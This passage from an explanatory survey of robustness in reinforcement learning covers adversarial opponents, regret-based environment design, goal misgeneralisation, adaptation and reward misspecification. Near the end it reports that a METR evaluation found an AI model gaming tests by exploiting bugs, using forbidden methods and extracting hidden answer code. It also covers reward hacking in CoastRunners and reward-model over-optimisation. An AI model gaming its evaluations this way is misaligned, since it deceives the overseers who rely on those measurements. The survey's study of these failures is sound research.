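Such ratings reveal little about robustness, as recent work on another game shows. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched in direct play differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per defence, so the exact gap is uncertain.

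Practising against a variety of opponents seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent trained alone with agents from league training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), two methods that build a population of opponents. In a two-player game, almost all the agents trained against others were harder to exploit than the one trained alone. But a newly trained PPO opponent eventually beat each of them in more than half its games.

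*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies games in which an adversary can remove some of an agent's legal actions. Across five learning algorithms and seven environments, agents trained by self-play coped badly when the adversary removed the actions that mattered most, and longer training did not help them recover. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This resembles the tuned forest, which is harmed by a gap in a firebreak but not by the loss of a random tree.

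### Generating tasks as the agent learns

The nine-round defence of KataGo kept producing new opponents, but only within one game. Unsupervised environment design keeps producing new tasks. The designer specifies what can vary, such as the walls, start and goal of a maze, and each combination is called a level. As the agent improves, an automatic process picks new levels for it to practise on.

Choosing the levels where the agent does worst amounts to the maximin rule of robust MDPs, but those levels are often impossible to solve. A generator that earns reward when the agent fails can wall off the goal, so every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing.

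Even a nearly impossible level can distort the choice of policy. Suppose policy A solves an ordinary level but fails on a very hard one, while policy B earns a small reward on both.

| Policy | Return, solvable level | Return, nearly impossible level | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Maximin picks B because its worst return is higher, even though B gives up 9 on the solvable level to gain 1 on the other. The alternative is to compare each policy with the best possible one on the same level θ:

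regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ)

If A and B are the only policies, A's regret is 0 on the solvable level and 1 on the other, while B's is 9 on the solvable level and 0 on the other. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is A. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 in response to Wald's work on maximin.

A and B conflict only if the agent cannot tell which level it is in. An agent that can tell the levels apart would follow A on the first and B on the second, with no regret on either.

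Regret is also a better objective for a level generator. Regret is zero on a level that nobody can solve, because even the best policy fails, and on a level that the agent has mastered. A generator that maximises regret should therefore choose levels that are possible but that the agent has not yet solved, and these become harder as the agent improves.

### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

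To calculate regret, the generator would have to know the best possible return on every level. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it with a second agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The main agent (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) both attempt it.
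3. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise this difference, while the protagonist learns to lower it.

If the antagonist scores 10 and the protagonist 3, the generator earns 7. If the generator walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and it earns nothing. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three learners reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED's agents did better than those trained with domain randomisation or with a generator that only minimised their return. But the learners are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and a weak antagonist can make a hard level look impossible.

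*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) describes a method that draws random levels, scores each by how badly the agent's critic predicted the return, and replays high-scoring levels more often. It doesn't need a learned generator or a second agent. The chance of replaying a level depends on its rank by score. In one simple version, three levels have weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, so the agent spends 55%, 27% and 18% of its replays on them. The method also gives extra weight to levels the agent has not visited recently, because their scores may be out of date.

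Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) connected this method to minimax regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Their version uses the agent's attempts at new random levels only to score those levels, and updates the agent's policy only on replayed levels. The agent learns from less of its experience, but this change strengthens the theoretical guarantee and improved the agent's performance on new levels.

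In a large space of possible levels, most randomly drawn ones may be useless. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), instead makes small changes to levels that have already proved useful. It might begin with an empty room, add a wall and keep the new level only if its estimated regret is high. Later edits build on earlier ones, so complex levels can develop without anyone designing them. On mazes much larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded more than twice as often as those of the next best method.

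These methods choose well among the levels they can build, but they can build levels only from parts the designer supplied. A maze generator that can place only walls and a goal will never produce a locked door. The agent may still learn something general about mazes that helps with locked doors, but the minimax-regret guarantee does not cover mazes that contain them.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

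Replay methods without a second agent often estimate regret from positive surprise, the amount by which an agent's returns exceed its critic's prediction. This estimate can be wrong, as in the earlier two-action example. Suppose that on one level the agent correctly takes the risky action, which gives a reward of 10 nine times in ten and averages 9. Its regret is 0, but its return exceeds the prediction of 9 by 1 in nine episodes out of ten, so its average positive surprise is 0.9. Suppose that on an identical level the agent takes the safe action, which always gives 8. Its regret is now 1, but its returns never exceed the prediction, so the estimated regret is 0. The method would replay the first level instead of the second, where the agent could still improve.

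In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual estimates of an agent's regret tracked its success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. In a simulated robot-navigation task, the leading environment-design methods did no better than well-tuned domain randomisation.

They proposed a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its "learnability" is

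p(1 − p)

A level's learnability is highest when the agent succeeds on it half the time. One training method draws a large batch of random levels, has the agent try each one several times, and trains it on a mixture of the most learnable levels and new random ones. This method outperformed existing environment-design methods in grid mazes and robot navigation.

The table compares learnability with true regret, for levels where the best policy always succeeds unless the level is impossible.

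| Level | Agent's success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting levels by learnability leaves out those with the highest regret, which the agent could solve but never does, so it loses the minimax-regret guarantee. But learnability is easy to measure, and it selects levels where the agent both succeeds and fails. The agent may reach the omitted levels later, if practice on easier levels raises its success rate on the omitted ones above zero.

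Rutherford and colleagues also changed how agents are tested. Researchers had usually evaluated agents on a small set of hand-designed levels, which may happen to suit one method. The new test samples many solvable levels and averages the agent's success over the fraction where it does worst, much like CVaR. This measures robustness more directly, but only on levels from the same generator.

### When minimax regret stops teaching

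Perfect estimates of regret would not solve every problem, because some regret is impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose a maze hides a prize worth 10 behind either the left or the right door, and the agent can't tell which. In each version of the maze, the best policy opens the correct door and earns 10. An agent that has to guess averages 5 at best, so its regret cannot fall below 5 however long it trains.

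Suppose the agent scores 6 in ordinary mazes, where it could learn to score 10. Its regret there is only 4, so a generator that maximises regret keeps choosing mazes with the hidden prize. The agent already satisfies the minimax-regret rule, because no policy can reduce the largest regret below 5. It therefore stops improving in ordinary mazes, although better play there would not make its guesses about the hidden prize worse.

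Beukman and colleagues propose training in stages. Once the agent has reduced the largest regret as far as it can, their method fixes its behaviour in the situations that arise in the levels with that regret. It then trains the agent to minimise the largest regret in the remaining levels, and repeats the process. In their experiments, agents trained this way continued to improve after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

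Regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose someone discovers a policy C that scores 12 on the nearly impossible level and −5 on the solvable one. The largest regrets are now 12 for A, 11 for B and 15 for C, so minimax regret switches from A to B, even though neither has changed and C is the worst of the three by this rule. In an open-ended environment, where people and agents keep finding new strategies, the discovery of a new policy can by itself change which policy counts as most robust.

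### When the opponent is part of the level

In games, a level may be difficult only against certain opponents. An opponent that is good at hiding, for instance, is a threat only where there are walls to hide behind. MAESTRO, one of the methods in Samvelyan's thesis, therefore searches for difficult pairs of opponent and level. It keeps a population of past opponents and stores a separate collection of high-regret levels for each. In examples from a laser-tag game and a car race, combining the hardest opponent on average with the hardest level on average would have missed the pair with the highest regret.

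The thesis also uses regret, in a method called MADRID, to find faults in an agent that has finished training. MADRID searches for situations where TiZero, a strong program for a simulated football game, does worse than a reference policy would. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps the worst situation found in each, which produces a map of TiZero's weaknesses. One of them involved the offside rule. Like KataGo, TiZero played well on average but still made mistakes that another player would avoid. A designer could use such a map to choose new training levels, though the Go experiments suggest that fixing the faults on the map would not remove those it missed.

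### Keeping to the intended goal

A new situation can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal during training. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it to the end. The training reward was correct, but because the coin was always at the end, pursuing either one earned the same reward.

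Training on levels that separate the two goals would fix this, but such levels may be rare. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that lies in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds in 99% of random mazes, so learning to look for the cheese would raise its success rate by only one percentage point. But its regret is highest in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If a generator produced such mazes half the time, learning the right goal would raise the mouse's training success rate from 50% to 100%.

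*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests this idea by varying the share of levels that distinguish between the goals. In a maze task called Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Domain randomisation still produced agents with the wrong goal at shares where the regret-based methods did not. The generators picked the distinguishing levels disproportionately often, as the theory predicts. One way of estimating regret was an exception in a task called Keys and Chests, so this protection also depends on a good estimate.

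This evidence favours minimax regret more clearly than the general tests do, probably because random sampling tends to neglect rare but informative levels. But the generator can only amplify a difference between goals if some of its levels reward them differently. If every maze it can build has the cheese in the corner, pursuing either goal earns the same return, and no choice of levels can distinguish them.

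## Is it better to adapt to change than to hedge against it?

Training on varied levels prepares an agent before deployment. If the agent then behaves the same way in every environment, it has to hedge by choosing behaviour that is acceptable in all of them. An adaptive policy uses its experience after deployment to identify which environment it is in, then does what works best there. Adapting can earn more reward than any hedge, but only if the agent can collect the information without giving up too much reward, survive collecting it, and use it before the environment changes again.

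### What a test is worth

In the two-action example, the risky action averages 9 in the nominal environment and 6 after the shift, while the safe action always gives 8. Suppose the agent can pay a cost c to learn the current failure chance before it acts. It then takes the risky action if the shift has not happened and the safe action if it has. If the shift has probability p, the average reward is

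(1 − p) × 9 + p × 8 − c = 9 − p − c

Testing beats always playing safe when p < 1 − c. It beats always taking the risky action, which averages 9 − 3p, when p > c/2. If testing reduces the reward by 0.2 (c = 0.2), it is therefore the best option when the probability of the shift is between 0.1 and 0.8.

| Probability of the shift | Always risky | Always safe | Test first, at a cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
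| 0.05 | 8.85 | 8 | 8.75 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 | 8 | 8.47 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 8 | 7.9 |

The information is most valuable when the chance of failure is one third, where the two actions have equal average reward. Even there it raises the average reward by only ⅔, so a test that uses up more reward than that isn't worth running for a single episode. But one test can serve many episodes if the chance of failure stays the same. A test that uses up 3 units of reward takes only 0.3 per episode when spread over ten, which makes it the best option for any chance of failure between 0.15 and 0.7.

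### Planning to learn

Often the only way to test for the shift is to try the risky action. If the probability of the shift is 0.4, the risky action averages 7.8 and the safe action 8, so an agent that considers only the next episode plays safe and learns nothing. If it tries the risky action and succeeds, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the shift to 0.31, and the risky action becomes the better choice, at 8.08. If it fails, the probability rises to 0.73 and the agent returns to the safe action. With two episodes left, trying the risky action first gives an average total of 15.86, compared with 16 for playing safe. With three left, it gives 24.06 compared with 24, so the trial is just worthwhile.

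A Bayes-adaptive agent makes this calculation at every step by treating its belief as part of the state. The belief b is the probability it gives to each possible environment, and b′ is the belief after it sees the next outcome:

V(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + γV(s′, b′) ]

This equation averages over the possible environments, whereas the robust Bellman equation takes the worst one, and the agent can use evidence to narrow them down. An action's value also includes the benefit of what the agent learns from it. Solving the equation exactly is practical only for the smallest problems, because the agent has to plan for every belief it might reach.

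Designers approximate the solution by training a network with a memory on many different tasks. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) interprets many such systems as amortised Bayes-adaptive control, which means that most of the computation happens during training. After deployment the network's weights stay fixed, and its behaviour changes only because its record of past events grows.

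### Uncertainty left over from training

An agent that has practised in only a few environments is still uncertain about the next one, even if it can see everything there. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. With enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the policy that maximises training reward relies on maps. However, the robot will work only in new zoos. If it can read only 80% of their maps, looking through windows lowers its success rate by 5 percentage points in the training zoos but raises it by 15 in the new ones.

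Ghosh and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In their *epistemic POMDP*, the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Each episode draws an environment E from the probabilities that remain after the agent has seen its training data D, and a policy's score is

average over E ~ P(E | D) of J(π, E)

If the designer's initial probabilities are right, this score equals the policy's expected return in deployment. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is then the best one to deploy, although it may not be optimal in training. But no evidence can raise the probability of an environment that started at zero, so this approach, like an uncertainty set, has difficulty with surprises the designer did not include.

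Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on 10,000 images of clothing to guess what each one showed. It kept guessing until it was right or had made 20 guesses, and lost 1 point for each wrong guess. When its first guess about a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess to the end. Two variants performed as well as the DQN in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

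Suppose only two labels are plausible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that always guesses the likelier one makes 4 wrong guesses on average, because all 20 of its guesses are wrong on one image in five. An agent that rules out each label that fails averages 0.2. An agent without memory does best by choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here those probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓, and the agent averages about 0.8 wrong guesses. Randomising is therefore a useful hedge for an agent that cannot adapt, but it works much less well than remembering which guesses have failed.

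The best hedge can even be an action that isn't the best choice in any environment. In another example from the paper, two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting gives 0. An agent without memory does best by waiting forever, but an agent with memory can try either of the first two actions once, for an average reward of −0.5, and then get 1 at every later step.

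### Hedging where the agent is unsure

LEEP, the method Ghosh and colleagues propose, trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. It acts decisively where the four agree and randomly where they disagree. A penalty during training keeps the four policies similar.

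Maximum-entropy learning spreads randomness more evenly across an agent's choices, which can make it fail far more often. Suppose an agent makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and the reward is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. Without memory, the agent should pick its first direction at random and keep going that way, which succeeds half the time. If it also turns the other way 10% of the time at each later choice, it succeeds only about 7% of the time.

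Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on the full range. Over five seeds, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not.

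*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) later compared LEEP with ExpGen, which also trains several policies but switches to a learned exploration policy when they disagree. The table gives its scores for Maze.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.45 | 5.78 |
| LEEP | 9.84 | 6.78 |
| ExpGen | 9.71 | 8.33 |

Exploring when unsure thus gained more than randomising did. Neither method lost any training score in Maze, but LEEP scored below PPO in the other seven games where the paper lists training scores. The largest gap was in Miner, where LEEP scored 1.9 and PPO scored 12.86. Ghosh and colleagues had found LEEP's training scores equal to or higher than PPO's in all four of their games, including three of those seven, so the loss in training score seems to depend on the implementation.

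### A robot that feels its load

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, which lets a four-legged robot gather the information it needs with almost no extra effort. In simulation, the walking policy receives eight numbers that summarize 17 facts about the robot's situation, such as payload, friction and the strength of each motor. A real robot cannot measure most of these facts directly. But a heavy load makes its legs move differently than commanded, so a second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. The robot updates the estimate ten times a second as it walks.

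The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges of conditions than training and changed the conditions about once a second. A policy that hedged through domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of episodes, and the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5%. An expert policy that was given the true conditions reached 76.2%, so adaptation closed about 80% of the gap between the randomised policy and the expert. The adaptive policy also travelled farther than the randomised one, averaging 1.34 metres compared with 1.13. Without its estimates of the conditions, the adaptive policy did worse than the randomised one, succeeding in only 52.1% of episodes.

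The real robot carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate when it used the adaptive policy. With the policy's estimator switched off and a load above 8 kilograms, the robot rarely fell but did not move forward. The researchers ran at most five trials for each policy and load, and did not test the randomised policy on the real robot.

### Hedging and adapting side by side

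*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot either carried 15 kilograms, about 80% of its own weight, or moved on a slippery floor. Both conditions were outside the narrow training range but inside the wide one. The paper's method used about 30 minutes of data from the new condition to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, then retrained the policy inside that model. The table gives the percentage of ten-second commands that the robot completed, averaged over three seeds.

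| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| Wide randomisation | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid motor adaptation, trained on the wide range | 70.0 | 94.7 |
| New policy for the estimated mass and friction | 96.0 | 0 |
| Learned model and retraining | 97.3 | 98.7 |

The policy trained with wide randomisation scored zeros because Dai and colleagues required upright walking, and it had learned to walk on its knees. That gait kept it stable across the whole range, so the comparison measures what the policy gave up for robustness more than any tendency to fall.

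Adapting to a wrong estimate can also be worse than not adapting. In one case, the method that estimates mass and friction used the slippery-floor data to put the friction coefficient at 0.89, when it was really 0.25. The policy trained for 0.89 failed every time, while the narrow policy, which had not adapted, completed over half the commands.

In trials on the real robot, the narrow policy failed all five trials in each condition. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. These trials did not include the other methods.

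A simpler way to adapt is to choose among ready-made models. *LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) runs up to 10,000 simulators in parallel, each with a different payload, slope or other condition, and plans with whichever has best predicted the robot's recent movements. The controller succeeded in 97.5% of 200 simulated trials with changing conditions, compared with 25.5% for one that kept its original model and 98.5% for one that always received the correct model.

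That large gap is between the adaptive controller and a nominal controller, not a robust one. When Jung and colleagues tested two domain-randomised PPO policies on the task with a shifting payload, both reached the goal in the example runs, while ordinary PPO fell. The randomised policies also took less than a millisecond to compute each step, compared with about 14 milliseconds for the adaptive controller. If a hedge covers the change with little loss of reward, adaptation adds only computation. The bank of simulators is also fixed in advance, so it can leave out the condition that matters, just as an uncertainty set can.

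### Adapting to whole new tasks

Walking robots adapt to a few physical quantities, while AdA, the DeepMind agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), had to discover unfamiliar rules. In its simulated 3D world, touching two objects together might turn them into a third, and AdA might not know which objects would combine or what they would produce. There were over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

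In training, AdA attempted each task up to six times. It kept its memory when the world reset between attempts, so exploring in an early attempt could raise its reward in later ones. An automatic curriculum chose tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. After training, with its weights fixed, AdA solved unseen tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. A standard recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, and success required an architecture that could look back over specific past events.

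Later work has extended this approach to other kinds of agent:

- *LocoFormer* (2025) applies a long memory to walking with many different bodies. Training takes far more resources than for a specialist policy, and its designers had to build the space of tasks by hand.
- *Vintix II* (2026) trains one model on 209 tasks from 10 domains and sets aside 46 others for testing. It reports much better results on unseen tasks than earlier models of its kind, which had adapted well mainly to tasks from their training.
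- *VLRLA* (2026) adds memory-based adaptation to π₀.₅, the robot model from the battery-insertion test. Success rose by an average of 17.6 percentage points on six tasks from its training and 7.3 on six new ones.

The robot gains are measured against π₀.₅ without adaptation, so they do not show whether a robust version would have done as well. They also shrink by more than half on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most in an open-ended environment.

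Learning from earlier tasks can also make an agent less careful with new ones. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared 14 ways for a language model to learn from earlier tasks in the same code repository, database or other environment. Agents that kept their experience as text in the model's input often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, which is dangerous only when that task differs from the earlier ones.

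### Caution can prevent learning

A maximin agent never tests whether the shift has happened. In the two-action example, always playing safe has a worst case of 8. If the agent tests first, its worst case is that the shift has happened, in which case it plays safe anyway and ends up with 8 − c. Any positive c makes this worse than 8, so the agent stays with the safe action forever, even if the risky one would earn more in every episode from now on.

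Minimax regret does not have this problem. Testing has a regret of c whether or not the shift has happened. Without testing, the agent can do no better than a maximum regret of ⅔, which it gets by playing safe two-thirds of the time. It should therefore test whenever c is less than ⅔.

Ordinary reward maximisation can also discourage exploration if training rewards each episode separately. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that language agents trained this way struggle with tasks that require active exploration. Its method, which counts reward across several attempts as AdA's training did, improved performance by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a shopping task.

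Some caution still helps an agent learn. When Dai and colleagues retrained their policy inside the learned model, they subtracted a penalty wherever different parts of the model disagreed, much as MOPO does with fixed data. On the slippery floor, the policy succeeded 93.6% of the time with a moderate penalty. Success was 77.6% with no penalty, because the policy exploited the model's mistakes, and 60.4% with a penalty ten times as strong as the moderate one, because the policy stayed so close to familiar behaviour that it hardly improved.

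### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a bad test has cost the agent a fixed amount. If a test can destroy the agent, a longer future no longer makes it worthwhile, because the agent has more to lose as well as more to gain. Suppose a test destroys the robot with probability q and otherwise reveals the failure chance for all N remaining episodes. Testing is better than always playing safe only if

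(1 − q)(9 − p)N > 8N, or q < (1 − p)/(9 − p)

The number of episodes left, N, cancels out, so at a shift probability of one third, the robot should refuse any test with more than a 1 in 13 chance of destroying it, however many episodes remain. The limit is lower if its destruction would also hurt people.

Kumar and colleagues decided against collecting practice data in each new place. They argue that an untrained robot on rocks would fall often and damage itself, so even three to five minutes of data might be impractical. Their robot learns to adapt in simulation, where falls do no damage, and afterwards learns only from walking it would have done anyway. Dai and colleagues did collect data on their real robot. The policies they used came from the same training process as one that failed every trial under the new conditions. They limited the risk by choosing policies that remained controllable,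 and they list safer data collection as future work.

Practice in a simulator makes real tests safer only if the simulator includes the dangers found in the real environment. An agent that has never encountered an irreversible mistake in training has no basis for predicting one. Hedging is therefore most useful for the few actions that could stop the agent from learning any further, and adapting is more useful for the rest.

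### Change that never ends

In a non-stationary MDP, the transition rule or the reward function changes over time, so what the agent has learned goes out of date and it has to keep testing. Suppose the risky action's chance of failure switches between 0.1 and 0.4 with a 1% probability per episode in either direction, and each test reduces reward by 0.2. The best policy is to test about every five episodes, which earns 8.43 on average, compared with 8 for always playing safe and 7.5 for always taking the risky action. If each test instead reduces reward by 3, testing every 20 episodes still earns about 8.2. But if the environment also switches ten times as often, the information goes out of date before the agent can gain enough from it to make up for the test, and always playing safe is the best option.

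An agent that learns from ordinary experience has to choose how much of it to use. Jung and colleagues varied how many recent movements their controller used to pick a simulator. Using too few made the controller vulnerable to measurement noise, while using too many let data from before the change mislead it. Of the numbers they tried, 25 worked best. The controller also keeps its current simulator unless another predicts clearly better, which prevents pointless switching when the robot's movements reveal little about which simulator is more accurate.

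When conditions change, an agent may need different rewards as well as different actions. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated creatures that adjust their reward functions from experience and pass these functions on to their offspring. The population abandoned a harmful behaviour that was initially rewarded, and responded appropriately to new objects. The study measured success only by survival, so it is not evidence that an agent would keep to its designer's goal.

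### Networks that stop learning

An agent that keeps changing its weights can eventually lose the ability to learn. After long training on changing tasks, a neural network may learn the next one more slowly than a new network would, or not at all. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is inactive units. A common type of unit outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. If training makes that total negative for every situation the agent meets, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, so training has no signal to revive it. Another cause is that weights tend to grow, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

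AdA and rapid motor adaptation avoid this problem by keeping their weights fixed after training. But AdA's memory resets at the end of each episode, so it cannot use what it learned in one task in the next. An agent that has to accumulate skills over years probably needs to change its weights, and its designer can then restart inactive units or penalise large weights to limit the problem.

Conservative updates limit how far a policy can move at once. In PPO, this limit stops one misleading batch of data from ruining a skill. It also helped Dai and colleagues adapt a policy with only 30 minutes of data, because the retrained policy stayed close to the original and the data had to cover only similar behaviour. But the limit also slows recovery after an abrupt change. If each update closes a tenth of the gap to the new best policy, closing 90% of it takes 22 updates, so a policy in an environment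 that changes every ten updates never catches up.

Limiting the size of each update does not prevent loss of plasticity, because thousands of small updates can still add up to large weights and inactive units. PPO restricts changes in the agent's choice of actions, but it does not directly limit weight growth or keep units active. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights acts on the network more directly, but if it is too strong, it stops the agent from learning behaviour that the new environment requires.

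## What if the reward itself is wrong?

A robust policy usually gives up some reward, which is a loss only if the reward measures what the designer wants. Often the designer can supply only a proxy reward, which approximates the true reward. If an agent earns part of its proxy reward by doing something useless or harmful, a policy that gives up that part loses nothing the designer wants.

### A boat that never finishes

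The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are meant to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

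Suppose the human players scored 100 points. An agent that stopped circling and raced as they did would give up 20 points and finish the course. The price of robustness, as defined earlier, would be 20, even though the designer would be better off.

Current AI models present the same problem on a larger scale. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests such models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

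| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The estimates come from a test and do not show what in training led to the cheating, but they show how far a proxy can be from the intended measure. If a developer rewarded a model for passing such tests without checking how it passed, a model that stopped cheating would lose a lot of proxy reward.

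### True reward rises, then falls

A proxy can be useful at first but become harmful as training continues, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models that learn from human preferences. Such training normally uses a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models to score well with those proxies. Because the gold model defined the true reward, they could measure it at every stage.

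They expressed the results in terms of distance from the starting policy π₀:

d = √KL(π‖π₀)

The true reward, set to 0 at the start, followed a different curve for each of two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning uses PPO to change the model itself.

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

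The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true reward would peak at 1 when the answer with the highest proxy score was chosen from about 147. With 60,000 answers, the true reward would fall to 0.66, even though the proxy score would be higher. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

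Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, however high the proxy goes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping. Over-optimisation is therefore partly a problem of distribution shift caused by the agent's own training.

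Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their true reward fell more slowly. Making the language model larger did not change much, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL distance. More preference data generally helped too, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, so these methods do not avoid overoptimization.

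### The geometry of over-optimisation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward can rise and then fall in an MDP. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and training pushes the policy as far as possible in that direction. The environment limits which frequencies are possible, and the possible ones form a solid with flat sides.

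Suppose the warehouse robot has three hours to divide between delivering boxes and tidying shelves. An hour of delivering is really worth 2 and an hour of tidying 1, but the designer has swapped the two numbers in the proxy reward used for training. The robot starts out idle, and each training step changes how it spends its time in whichever way raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage of training | Hours delivering | Hours tidying | Proxy reward | True reward |
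|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three hours in use | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

While the robot has idle time, the steepest direction adds two hours of tidying for every hour of delivering, which also raises the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing delivering with tidying, and each hour replaced adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward. The error in the proxy is the same throughout, but it does no harm until the policy uses all the available time.

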